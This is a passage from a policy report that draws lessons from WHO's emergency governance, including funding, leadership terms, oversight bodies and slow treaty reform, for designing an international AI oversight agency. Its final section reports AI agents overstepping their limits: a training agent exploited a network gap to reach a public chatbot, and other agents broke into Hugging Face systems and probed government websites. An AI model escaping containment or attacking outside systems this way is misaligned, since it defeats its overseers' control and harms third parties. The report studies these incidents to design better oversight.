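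The increases did help. Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that without them WHO would be in "a far worse situation", according to UN News (2026). Fees are also steadier than gifts. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) described a draft German budget that cut global health funding while the country's WHO fee rose slightly.

But governments do not always pay their fees. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that in May 2026 members still owed more than $184 million in fees for 2025, and that nine had lost their votes for failing to pay. The base budget was $420 million short, and WHO was reducing its staff by nearly a quarter.

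WHO also has a contingency fund that is supposed to hold $100 million for the first days of an outbreak. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks before Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, it held $17.6 million. An AI agency should fill such a fund from compulsory fees, because donors are least interested in it when nothing has gone wrong.

### The Director-General's freedom to act

The Director-General has strong formal powers, but the panel found that political pressure makes them hard to use. The Director-General needs governments' money, their permission to send experts and, in a first term, their votes for re-election.

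A Director-General serves five years and can win re-election once. The panel proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General and the directors of WHO's regional offices, so that they would not have to seek the support of governments they might need to criticise.

The record only weakly supports this idea. Tedros had already won his second term when he went against his advisers on mpox in 2022 and acted before they met on Ebola in 2026. But Chan quickly declared the H1N1 emergency in her first term and delayed over Ebola in 2014 in her second and final term, so the hope of re-election cannot explain that delay. A single term would still remove one source of pressure, but governments would lose their chance to vote out a poor leader.

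Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* explains that WHO's regional offices answer both to the Director-General and to committees of governments in their own region, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. A regional director also has a reason not to embarrass the governments that chose them. An AI agency may need regional offices, but its head should appoint their directors.

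In November 2026, the seven candidates to succeed Tedros as WHO Director-General all supported scientific independence but differed sharply on how to fund the organization, according to *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

### The Executive Board and its emergencies committee

The Executive Board is supposed to see that WHO carries out the Assembly's decisions. It has 34 technically qualified members who serve for three years, according to WHO's *158th session of the Executive Board*. The Independent Panel concluded that the Board had failed to act as an executive body during COVID-19.

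The Board had a good opportunity to act early, because it opened a regular session on 3 February 2020, four days after Tedros declared the emergency. He briefed governments on the outbreak on 4 February, but the Board did not hold a special session on COVID-19 until October. A board that normally meets twice a year, with a long agenda each time, cannot guide the response to a fast-moving outbreak.

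The panel recommended a standing committee for emergencies. Austria proposed one, and the Board created it in May 2022. The committee was to meet at short notice when the Director-General declared an emergency. At other times, according to PAHO (2023), it was to review the emergencies programme and advise the Board on strengthening and overseeing it.

The Standing Committee on Health Emergencies disappointed several governments. By February 2025, it had given no guidance on the emergencies programme. The Nordic and Baltic countries complained about this at a meeting described in *States doubtful on mandate extension for Standing Committee on Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2025), and asked what would be different if the whole Board met instead. Canada thought the committee had "not fulfilled its peace time potential". African governments wanted to fix its problems, while Bangladesh thought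 the new committee on carrying out the Regulations could take over its work. Governments extended its mandate by a year, and it was on the Board's agenda again in May 2026.

The new committee drew its members from the Board and could only advise. It could convene faster than the full Board but had no more time, knowledge or power. An AI agency's council would do better to give a few of its members authority to act between meetings, for example to release emergency money within hours.

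### What the oversight committee achieved

The Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee can examine WHO's emergency work and publish criticism, but it cannot order changes. It originally reported to the Board and the Assembly. Since 2018, according to WHO, it has reported to the Assembly through the Director-General. It became permanent in 2023, and its remit grew to include other departments' work in emergencies.

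By March 2024 it had made 315 recommendations, and WHO counted 201 of them (64%) as fully carried out. A chart in WHO's report lists 53 of the others as in progress, 52 as open-ended, four as not started, four as depending on outsiders and one as rejected, although the report's text describes them all as open-ended.

That record is respectable, but WHO's staff did the counting, and a simple percentage gives an updated manual the same weight as a change in who controls the budget. The committee addressed only seven of its recommendations to governments, which had carried out three of them. Yet WHO blamed delays to most of the unfinished work on a shortage of money, which only governments and other donors can fix.

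The committee has been willing to criticise the Director-General. After Ebola, governments had made the head of the emergencies programme equal in rank to a deputy director-general and required candidates to compete for the post, so that nobody could push emergencies aside. In its 2026 report, the committee objected that the post had dropped a rank and that the Director-General now filled it directly. It called this "a substantial erosion of the position's institutional authority". It also worried that regional directors were gaining more control over emergency operations, and about a 23% fall in the emergencies workforce.

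Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* that governments paid little attention to the committee's concerns about management. An AI agency's council should have a fixed date by which it must reply publicly to each recommendation, including those addressed to governments.

### Sexual abuse during the Ebola response in Congo

In September 2020, The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published accounts from more than 50 women in eastern Congo who said that men working on the 2018–2020 Ebola response had demanded sex, often in exchange for jobs. Many of the women said the men worked for WHO.

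Tedros appointed Aïchatou Mindaoudou and Julienne Lusenge to co-chair an independent commission, which reported a year later. It identified 83 alleged perpetrators and confirmed that WHO had employed 21 of them. Nine women alleged rape. The commission found structural failures and individual negligence.

WHO had a policy against sexual exploitation and an office to investigate complaints. But many women did not know where to complain, or feared losing their jobs if they did. Some officials acted only on written complaints. In one case, WHO decided not to investigate because the woman was not a "beneficiary" of its aid and so fell outside the wording of its policy. UN investigators later cleared the managers in that case of misconduct, for much the same reason.

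The oversight committee did not uncover the abuse either. According to Devex's *Enough for Ebola, but not for pandemics?*, its report in late 2020 did not mention the allegations, although the committee's chair raised the problem of preventing such abuse when she presented the report. A committee that relies mainly on documents and managers will miss whatever the managers do not know or prefer not to pass on.

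WHO has since set up a department to prevent sexual misconduct, and its emergency operations must include preventive measures before they can draw on the contingency fund. The oversight committee noted 25 cases of sexual exploitation and abuse and 25 of sexual harassment in 2025. These figures cannot show whether the reforms are working, because a rise or fall could reflect a change in either the amount of abuse or people's willingness to report it.

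The internal audit office, which also investigates misconduct, still submits its annual report to the Director-General under the rules in WHO's *Report of the Internal Auditor* (2025), and the report then goes to the Assembly with any comments. This arrangement works for a dispute over travel expenses, but much less well when the complaint concerns the Director-General or a close colleague.

### Who should pay for an AI agency

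Governments, companies and philanthropists could all pay for an AI agency. Fees from governments are the most defensible source, but a large member can leave and stop paying. The agency could cap any one country's share at, say, 10%, and keep a year's salaries in reserve. With a lower cap, smaller countries would have to pay more.

Voluntary gifts from frontier developers would be the worst source of funding. A company that disliked an inspection could stop giving, and the agency's managers would know this even if the company never threatened it. Free computing power and staff on loan from developers create the same problem. Philanthropists are not always independent either, since some made their money in AI or still hold shares in developers.

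A compulsory levy is different because the company cannot withhold the money or choose how the agency spends it. The European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises for the full cost of supervising them. If an AI agency needed $300 million a year and frontier developers' annual sales in member countries were $150 billion, a levy of 0.2% on those sales would cover the whole budget. If a developer's home government left the agency, the developer would still owe the levy on its sales in the remaining member countries.

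But a levy can give companies influence if they help set its terms. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the regulator that reviews their products. Congress renews the scheme every five years, after the regulator negotiates targets with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although officials at the regulator disputed this.

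Companies that fund the agency will also want to know how it spends their money. Flu vaccine makers help to fund WHO's flu programme, and in November 2026 the drug industry demanded an audit of it. International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) called the demand "textbook" pharmaceutical capitalism. That seems too harsh without evidence that the industry wanted more than an audit. A company is entitled to ask whether an agency has wasted its money, provided that it cannot choose the auditor or withhold payment until it gets the findings it wants.

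It would probably be best for governments' fees to pay for the permanent staff and a levy to pay for inspections. The agency could then keep receiving reports and issuing warnings if either source failed.

### Hiring people who know the developers

WHO's average of $216,000 per post would attract few senior AI researchers, because frontier developers pay them several times as much. Those who did join might own shares in their former employer or hope to return to it. They could also be tempted to help a rival, or be biased against their former employer, especially if they had left after a quarrel.

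The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners knew which firms might hire them, so no company had to offer a bribe.

The agency cannot do without people from the industry, so it needs rules for particular conflicts:

| Conflict | Possible rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector recently worked for the developer | No decisions about that company for two years, though the inspector may answer colleagues' questions | The agency makes less use of its freshest knowledge |
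| The inspector owns shares or options | Sell them before starting | Some candidates would face large tax bills or lose shares they had not yet fully earned |
| The inspector hopes for a job at the developer | No work for an inspected company for a year after leaving, on full pay | The agency pays people who no longer work for it |
| A company or government still pays the inspector | The agency employs everyone who takes part in inspections | It loses cheap experts on loan |

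The last rule applies to governments as well as companies. In the 1990s, governments lent the UN many of its weapons inspectors for Iraq. In 1999, reports that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq badly damaged the inspectorate's reputation. The UN directly employed the inspectors of the body that replaced it. China and the United States would each have an obvious reason to refuse AI inspectors lent by the other's government.

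The agency could also limit how long people stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally limits staff to seven years, which brings in new people but forces out experienced inspectors. An AI agency would only need to move inspectors between developers every two or three years and pair inspectors who used to work for different employers.

### Who investigates the investigators

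The agency's staff could leak a developer's secrets, ignore a warning or mistreat a colleague. An internal office can handle routine complaints, but someone whom the agency's head does not control must be able to investigate the head.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a useful model. Since 1993, people who believe a Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to the panel's three members. Members serve one five-year term, cannot have worked for the Bank in the previous two years and can never work for it afterwards. They report to the Bank's board, not its president. But the board must approve each investigation, and the panel cannot order compensation.

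An AI agency's investigator could have similar terms, but should be free to open a case without the council's approval. Anyone should be able to complain, including an engineer at a developer or a hospital harmed by a late warning. The investigator should accept spoken and anonymous complaints, without requiring complainants to belong to a defined class of victims. The investigator should also actively look for problems, since the women in the Congo had little reason to trust a complaints office in Geneva.

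### How much control governments should have

Governments could misuse such controls. In April 2002 the United States led a successful vote to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom governments had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. The United States, the largest contributor to the budget, had threatened to withhold its money. The US government accused Bustani of mismanagement. He said it wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have undermined the case for war. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

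The case for a strong secretariat is that governments are often parties to an incident. If an American model escapes its developer's control, the US and Chinese governments will both have an interest in how the agency describes the event. If the agency's head needs both governments' approval to issue a warning, it may come too late.

The case for tighter control is also serious. The agency would hold information that could help thieves steal a dangerous model, and a false alarm could shut down services that millions of people use. Its staff would be unelected, and many would have come from the industry. Governments are unlikely to share military secrets with an agency they cannot discipline.

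These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. Governments should control the agency's budget, security rules and legal powers. They should set the budget for several years at a time so that they cannot use it to punish the agency for a single finding. Governments should not be able to edit an inspector's report, choose who inspects a company or hold back a warning. The agency's head could serve one seven-year term, and the council could dismiss them only after an outside tribunal had found misconduct or incapacity.

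Under those rules, a head who raised a very expensive false alarm in good faith would keep the job. Many governments would find that hard to accept. But if they could dismiss the head for an honest mistake, the next head would have a strong reason to delay raising an alarm.

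## Turning review findings into reform

No drafter will get every rule of an AI agency right, so the agency needs a way to correct its rules after a failure. In health, governments have acted on little of the advice they asked for. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. These had published 16 reports, but governments and WHO had never carried out most of the recommendations. The Review Committee on COVID-19 thought the world would have been better prepared if governments and WHO had acted on earlier Review Committees' reports from 2011, 2015 and 2016.

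The count is a little unfair. The secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that about half of the recommendations, such as "strengthening WHO", were too general to check easily. About a third of the panels had reported only since 2019 or had published only interim findings. Governments may also have been right to ignore some of the advice. The Review Committee's claim is easier to defend for particular proposals. For example, the 2016 committee proposed an intermediate level of alert, and the Emergency Committee twice asked for one in January 2020.

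### A council of leaders that never met

In February 2016, after the Ebola epidemic, the UN panel under Jakaya Kikwete asked the General Assembly to immediately create a high-level council on health crises. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a task force to follow up the panel's recommendations. In June 2017 the task force proposed something smaller, a temporary mechanism for reporting on the world's preparedness. WHO and the World Bank set up the resulting Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in May 2018, 27 months after the panel's proposal. The heads of the two organisations appointed its members.

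In autumn 2019 the board warned that the world was at acute risk of a devastating epidemic. The warning was correct and came about three months before the Wuhan cluster. But the board had no money to spend, and no government had to reply to it.

The Independent Panel revived the idea in 2021 as a Global Health Threats Council. Presidents and prime ministers would lead it, and the General Assembly would endorse its members. It would hold governments to account and allocate money from a new fund worth billions. The panel wanted the council set up by the end of that year, but no group of governments pushed for it. According to Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, some people wrongly assumed that the council had to be based in New York, and others feared that it would weaken WHO's authority. Some also worried that small delegations could not staff another body, which was reasonable because governments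 were soon negotiating amendments to the Regulations, a new treaty and a UN declaration at the same time.

By 2024 Clark and Johnson Sirleaf were proposing a "Champions Group" of current, former and future leaders who would argue for reform, as a fallback for the proposed council of leaders. The council still did not exist in December 2026. If the drafters of an AI agency's founding treaty want such a council, they should include it in the treaty, because governments are unlikely to add one later.

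### What became of the 2021 recommendations

The Independent Panel tried to avoid vague advice by naming who should carry out each recommendation and, usually, by when. The table compares 15 of the main recommendations with the situation in December 2026. Much of the evidence up to mid-2024 comes from Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, who were assessing governments' response to their own advice.

| Recommendation | Panel's deadline | What happened | Result |
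|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health Threats Council | End of 2021 | Governments never created it | Not carried out |
| Pandemic treaty | Within six months | The Assembly adopted one in May 2025, but it is not in force | Weaker form |
| Declaration by world leaders | End of 2021 | Governments adopted non-binding declarations in 2023 and 2026 | Weaker form |
| Membership fees at two thirds of WHO's base budget | May 2022 | Governments chose a target of half by 2030–2031 | Weaker form |
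| Single seven-year term for the Director-General | May 2022 | The five-year renewable term remains | Not carried out |
| Standing committee for emergencies | May 2022 | The Executive Board created it on time | Carried out |
| New benchmarks for preparedness | End of 2021 | WHO published them in December 2023 | Carried out |
| Universal peer review of preparedness | End of 2021 | WHO ran voluntary trials | Weaker form |
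| Preparedness checks in the International Monetary Fund's regular country reviews | End of 2021 | No meaningful progress by June 2024 | Not carried out |
| Global surveillance system | End of 2021 | WHO opened an intelligence hub in 2021, but national systems remain poorly connected | Weaker form |
| Immediate publication of outbreak information | May 2021 | WHO must still seek verification first | Weaker form |
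| Short-notice investigations in any country | May 2021 | Governments left this out of the amendments | Not carried out |
| Precautionary declarations based on clear criteria | May 2022 | The amendments addressed this in part | Weaker form |
| Fund paying $5–10 billion a year for preparedness and up to $100 billion in a crisis | End of 2021 | The Pandemic Fund opened in 2022 and had about $2 billion in commitments by mid-2024 | Weaker form |
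| Permanent platform for vaccines, tests and supplies | Medium term | Temporary arrangements exist, while the treaty's permanent ones wait for it to take effect | Weaker form |

Two of the 15 recommendations count as carried out, nine as carried out in weaker form and four as not carried out. The two that were carried out gave nobody power over governments, since one created a committee that can only advise and the other a set of benchmarks. The four that were not carried out would all have let someone else judge governments or reduced governments' control over WHO.

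Some of these verdicts are debatable. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf gave their top grade to only two recommendations, the benchmarks and immediate publication. The grade for immediate publication seems generous, because WHO already had much of the power to do this.

The panel's timetable was also unrealistic. It wanted the Assembly to give WHO the power by May 2021 to publish outbreak information immediately and investigate anywhere, but its report came out on 12 May, 12 days before the Assembly opened. Governments then took up the reforms piece by piece, although the panel had warned that reform would fail if they did.

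### Months from advice to law

The 2024 amendments were the second set since the pandemic began. In May 2022 the Assembly adopted a small first set, which mainly changed the amendment procedure. It cut the time governments have to reject a future amendment from 18 months to ten, and the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months after WHO's notice to 12. The old procedure still applied to these changes, so they took two years to come into force, from 28 May 2022 to 31 May 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

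The next day, 1 June 2024, the Assembly adopted the larger set of amendments by consensus. It was the last day of the session, and the talks had nearly collapsed. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals but kept far fewer. WHO formally notified governments on 19 September, which gave them until 19 July 2025 to object, as a minister explained to the UK Parliament. The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline, in a joint statement by its health secretary and secretary of state (HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025)). Argentina, Israel and Italy also rejected them.

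| Reform | Proposed | Took effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee for emergencies | May 2021 | May 2022 | 12 |
| Pandemic Fund | May 2021 | September 2022 | 16 |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | February 2016 | May 2018 | 27 |
| 2024 amendments | May 2021 | September 2025 | 52 |
| Pandemic Agreement | May 2021 | Not in force by December 2026 | 67 so far |

Of the 52 months the amendments took, governments needed about 18 to start negotiating and about 18 more to agree. WHO then took nearly four months to send its notice, and the opt-out waiting period took the remaining 12, less than a quarter of the total. Halving the waiting period again would save only six months, so a drafter should worry more about how long governments take to start negotiating and to agree.

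The Pandemic Agreement has taken even longer. A committee of the Assembly approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. Governments must still finish the annex on pathogens, which they aim to do by May 2027, and then 60 of them must ratify the treaty. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf thought ratification could take three years or more. If both estimates hold, the treaty will take effect around the middle of 2030, nine years after the panel asked governments to adopt one within six months.

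### Why the advice goes unused

Leaders lose interest once an emergency ends. The panel had wanted them to meet at the UN in 2021, while COVID-19 was still at its height. They did not meet until September 2023, and only 13 heads of state or government took part. In 2024, about half of the world's population had elections. Many voters wanted to forget the pandemic, and Clark and Johnson Sirleaf observed that pandemic readiness was not among politicians' promises.

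The cost of pandemic preparedness does not explain well why governments neglect it. A 2016 commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century. A hundred years of that spending comes to $450 billion, so it would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of the losses. But in 2019, foreign aid for pandemic preparedness was $374 million. The minister who funds a laboratory has probably left office by the time it helps stop an outbreak, and voters rarely notice outbreaks that were prevented.

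The panel's secretariat found that successful recommendations followed a recent crisis, had political attention and available money, and did not require reopening the Regulations. WHO's emergencies programme fits this description. The World Bank's pandemic bonds also fit it, but they paid out too late in 2020, so a reform that is easy to adopt may still be a bad one.

Consensus also gives reluctant governments a lot of influence. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations by a simple majority and treaties by two thirds, but governments prefer texts that nobody opposes. Many were sceptical of compulsory peer review, for example, and negotiators removed it from both the amendments and the draft treaty. Governments that are losing an argument can also move it to another forum, which was easy with several negotiations under way.

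For example, several delegations arrived at the UN meeting on pandemics of 25 September 2026 expecting to adopt a political declaration that day. In July diplomats had circulated the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), which would go forward unless somebody objected by a deadline. The draft described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The United States objected to what it called divisive ideologies and to the references to the unfinished annex. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the European Union accepted the declaration's aims but disliked its wording on compulsory licences, which let a government authorise copies of a patented medicine. Italy complained that the recent health agreements had stretched WHO's role beyond its mandate.

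The General Assembly then put the text to a vote and adopted it on 12 October by 153 to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The majority needed only 17 days to bypass the objections, which was easy because the declaration isn't binding. Outvoting the United States on a treaty would be less useful, since the treaty would still lack American money and laboratories.

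Finally, panels cannot require anyone to respond to their recommendations. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf found that governments had held "no meaningful discussion" of the proposed single seven-year term. There are decent arguments against the proposal, but governments did not have to make them. The Independent Panel had dissolved, and its former members tracked the recommendations in their own time, with grants from foundations. WHO's permanent oversight committee has had more of its advice carried out, though most of it was for WHO's staff, who are easier to get an answer from than governments.

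### Faster procedures in shipping, aviation and ozone

Shipping treaties show why silence should count as consent. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the members had formally accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances. Under the 1974 treaty, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

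Even under an opt-out rule, a country may need its parliament's approval. Germany's constitution required a law before the 2024 health amendments could bind the country, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. A government in that position may have to object first and withdraw the objection later.

Most of aviation's detailed rules are in technical annexes to the Chicago Convention. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote of its 36 governments. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members disapprove, and a country that cannot comply must say so. The council can also change the detailed instructions under an annex. On 22 February 2016 it used this power to ban lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft from 1 April, 39 days later.

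ICAO can also be slow. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, and ICAO's requirement that airlines track aircraft over the ocean every 15 minutes applied only from November 2018, 56 months later. The health amendments took four months less. Many airlines had to prepare new systems and procedures for tracking, whereas the battery ban required them to stop doing something.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone has a stronger procedure. If consensus fails, members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing members voting and most of the other members voting. The new limit binds all members six months after formal notice, and none can opt out. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each country ratifies separately. Members agreed on an amendment covering refrigerant gases in October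 2016, and it took effect in January 2019.

The European Union already uses a similar division for AI. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to the most capable class if it exceeds a threshold of computing power. The European Commission can change the threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. The Commission must also check every year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing.

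Fixed review dates like this solve the problem of getting started, which delayed the health amendments by 18 months, but they do not produce agreement. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference roughly every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed result.

A duty to reply to recommendations would address the silence that met the proposed seven-year term. Under aviation's Annex 13, a government that receives a safety recommendation from another country's crash investigators has 90 days to report what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The US transport department has the same deadline for replying to US accident investigators. The department can still refuse a recommendation, and even an accepted one can take decades to carry out. The investigators began calling for automatic train control around 1970, and American railways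 finished installing it on the required lines in December 2020.

An AI agency could require governments and developers to answer each recommendation publicly within 30 days, giving a date for action or a reason for refusal. The reviewers should stay in office for at least two years so that they can check the answers. They should also write recommendations that can be checked, unlike about half of those the earlier health panels made.

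### Which AI rules belong in a treaty

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. The leading position also changes quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. By 17 November, OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

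At Google's autumn pace, one company would release about 30 models during the 12-month waiting period under the health rules, and about 130 during the 52 months that the amendments took. Many releases are cheaper or faster versions of an existing model, and the pace may not last. But even if only one in ten brought a new danger, there would be three such releases during the waiting period and 13 over the 52 months. In ICAO's 39 days, the company would release about three models of any kind.

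No international procedure can keep up with individual models, so the treaty should not depend on their details. A duty to report any model that copies itself outside its developer's control will make as much sense in 2036 as it does now. A threshold of computing power may be out of date within a year if developers learn to build equally capable models with less. The drafter could sort the rules by how quickly they are likely to age:

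| Where the rule goes | What it covers | How it changes | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Duties to report and preserve evidence; inspectors' access; the power to declare an emergency; funding | Governments ratify an amendment | Years |
| Annex | The list of reportable events; reporting deadlines; which developers the rules cover | The council votes by two thirds, and governments have 60 days to opt out | Three to four months |
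| Technical instructions | Log formats, test methods and reporting forms | The agency's staff decide after consulting experts and developers | Two to four weeks |
| Temporary entry on the list | A kind of incident that nobody had foreseen | The agency's head adds it, and it lapses after 90 days unless the council confirms it | One day |

Governments will worry that their obligations will grow after they sign the treaty. Italy has made this complaint about WHO, and it is a fair concern about any body that can change its own rules. The treaty could therefore limit the annex to spelling out duties that governments have already accepted. The council could add tampering with a monitoring system to the list of reportable events, but it could not give inspectors a new right of entry or create a new fine. National parliaments could approve those limits once, when they ratify the treaty.

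The opt-out is a weakness because the United States or China could use it to exempt most frontier developers. The Montreal Protocol's method would prevent this, but only by requiring a majority that included the countries with frontier developers. Because there are so few of these countries, each would have something close to a veto. An opt-out is probably better for the list of reportable events, because one government's refusal would leave the rule in force everywhere else, including in markets where its companies want to sell.

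A fast procedure can also weaken rules quickly. A developer embarrassed by a report might persuade friendly governments to take that kind of event off the list. Removing an entry should therefore take longer than adding one. For example, it could take six months and require a published review by outside experts.

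## One AI incident run through the health procedures and a repaired version

OpenAI and the press have documented one AI incident, from September 2026, well enough to test the health rules on it. The incident caused no known harm, and OpenAI published an account within a week. An agency would also face worse incidents and less open companies, so a design that fails on this incident is unlikely to handle those.

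### What OpenAI knew and when it told others

On Sunday 20 September, OpenAI was training an unreleased research model on a search task. The model's agent was meant to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring raised an alert within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took two and a half hours to end the run.

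OpenAI's case for the safety of its training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

OpenAI published its notice on 25 September, according to TECH+'s *OpenAI、研究用AIエージェントがDNSの抜け穴を利用して外部チャットボットに接続* (2026). It had adopted a voluntary disclosure procedure four days before the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that simple cases were to become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones could take longer. The notice came out on the fifth business day, so OpenAI met its shortest deadline. It had been much slower before, as the earliest of the six incidents it disclosed with the new procedure dated from the previous October, about 11 months earlier.

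It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told any government about the September incident before 25 September. That day it also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and it warned the federal agencies concerned. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company decided to halt development hours after that disclosure. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a July attack in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

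Even the start of the September pause is hard to date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But in its September notice, OpenAI said it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause its other work on its most capable models. If Condon's timing is right, other frontier training may have continued for up to five days after the alert. An inspector with access to the computing logs could settle the question in minutes, but outsiders have to compare press reports.

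### The incident under two sets of rules

The table measures time from the alert. The column on what happened is factual, and the two columns on what the rules would have required are the author's construction. The copy of the Regulations replaces the member state with the US government and WHO with an AI agency. The repaired version adds what the health panels wanted: immediate publication, investigation at short notice, precaution while the facts are uncertain, and an alarm level below a full emergency. It also requires the company to report to its government and the agency at the same time, a change the health panels had no reason to propose.

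| Time since the alert | What happened | What a copy of the Regulations would have required (author's construction) | What a repaired version would have required (author's construction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | A member of staff acknowledged the alert | Nothing | OpenAI to report within 24 hours |
| 30 minutes | The run continued | Nothing | OpenAI to stop the run unless staff could show that the alert was false |
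| 2½ hours | Staff stopped the run by hand | Nothing | OpenAI to check that nothing connected with the run was still active |
| 1 day (21 September) | OpenAI had published nothing | The US government to assess the event, if it knew of it | OpenAI to have reported and to keep its logs; the agency to send other governments and developers a notice |
| 3 days (23 September) | OpenAI had still published nothing | The US government to notify the agency, if it had learned of the event at once, assessed it within 48 hours and judged it notifiable | OpenAI to let evaluators read the logs and check its other training runs for the same weakness |
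| 5 days (25 September) | OpenAI published its notice, and news of the wider pause followed | The agency to ask the US government to verify what it had just read | The agency to publish its own first findings, with or without consent |
| 6 days (26 September) | The pause continued | The US government to give a first reply | The agency to update or withdraw its notice |
| 11 days (1 October) | OpenAI ended the pause | Nothing | Evaluators to publish whether the repair worked, leaving OpenAI to decide when to resume |
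| 59 days (18 November) | OpenAI described its new safety measures | Nothing | OpenAI to have answered the evaluators' recommendations publicly |

### Where each design would have stalled

The copy of the Regulations would have stalled at once, because OpenAI would have decided whether to tell the US government about the incident. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework on how its practices align with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice, but neither the law nor the code seems to cover an agent that reaches a chatbot and hurts nobody. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the California law did not even cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

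If OpenAI had told the US government, officials there would have decided whether to notify the agency. The event was certainly unusual, but an official could have judged it neither serious nor likely to spread or lead to trade restrictions, and recorded it as not notified at this stage. That official would also have known President Donald Trump's view. In the same week, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

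The agency would therefore have learned of the incident from OpenAI's public notice on the fifth day. It could have asked the US government to verify the notice, and the government could have replied a day later that it was looking into the matter, leaving the agency with roughly the same information as the public.

The health panels' repairs would not have solved this by themselves, because an agency cannot use a right to publish immediately or investigate at short notice if it has not heard about the incident. Without direct reporting by the company, the agency would have done nothing until 25 September even under the repaired version.

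With direct reporting, the repaired version would have started on time, but it could still have stalled inside OpenAI, where somebody would have had to recognise the event as one on the agency's list. The company's procedure lets any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled, which would help. The evaluators might also have had trouble getting the logs if they had only the restricted access that OpenAI's pilot scheme gives outsiders. The US government could have objected to the inspection on security grounds, and if the treaty let it refuse, the agency would again have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

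Under the repaired procedures, other developers would have heard about the weakness four days earlier, and evaluators could have asked on the third day whether OpenAI's other training runs had the same weakness. The gain would probably have been small in this case, because the agent did no known damage. Four days would have mattered far more if the agent had copied the model to an outside server.

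### Differences from an outbreak

For five days, everyone outside OpenAI depended on the company to disclose the incident. In Wuhan, by contrast, the health commission sent urgent notices to the city's hospitals, and a business website had reported on one of the notices by the next morning. A government has to silence many doctors, patients and laboratories to hide an outbreak, whereas a company can keep an incident among a few employees.

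Outsiders sometimes see an AI incident first. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company over the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier warning signs. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. In both cases the agents had interacted with other organizations' systems in a way that looked hostile. The September agent, by contrast, used a public chatbot, whose operator had little reason to notice it.

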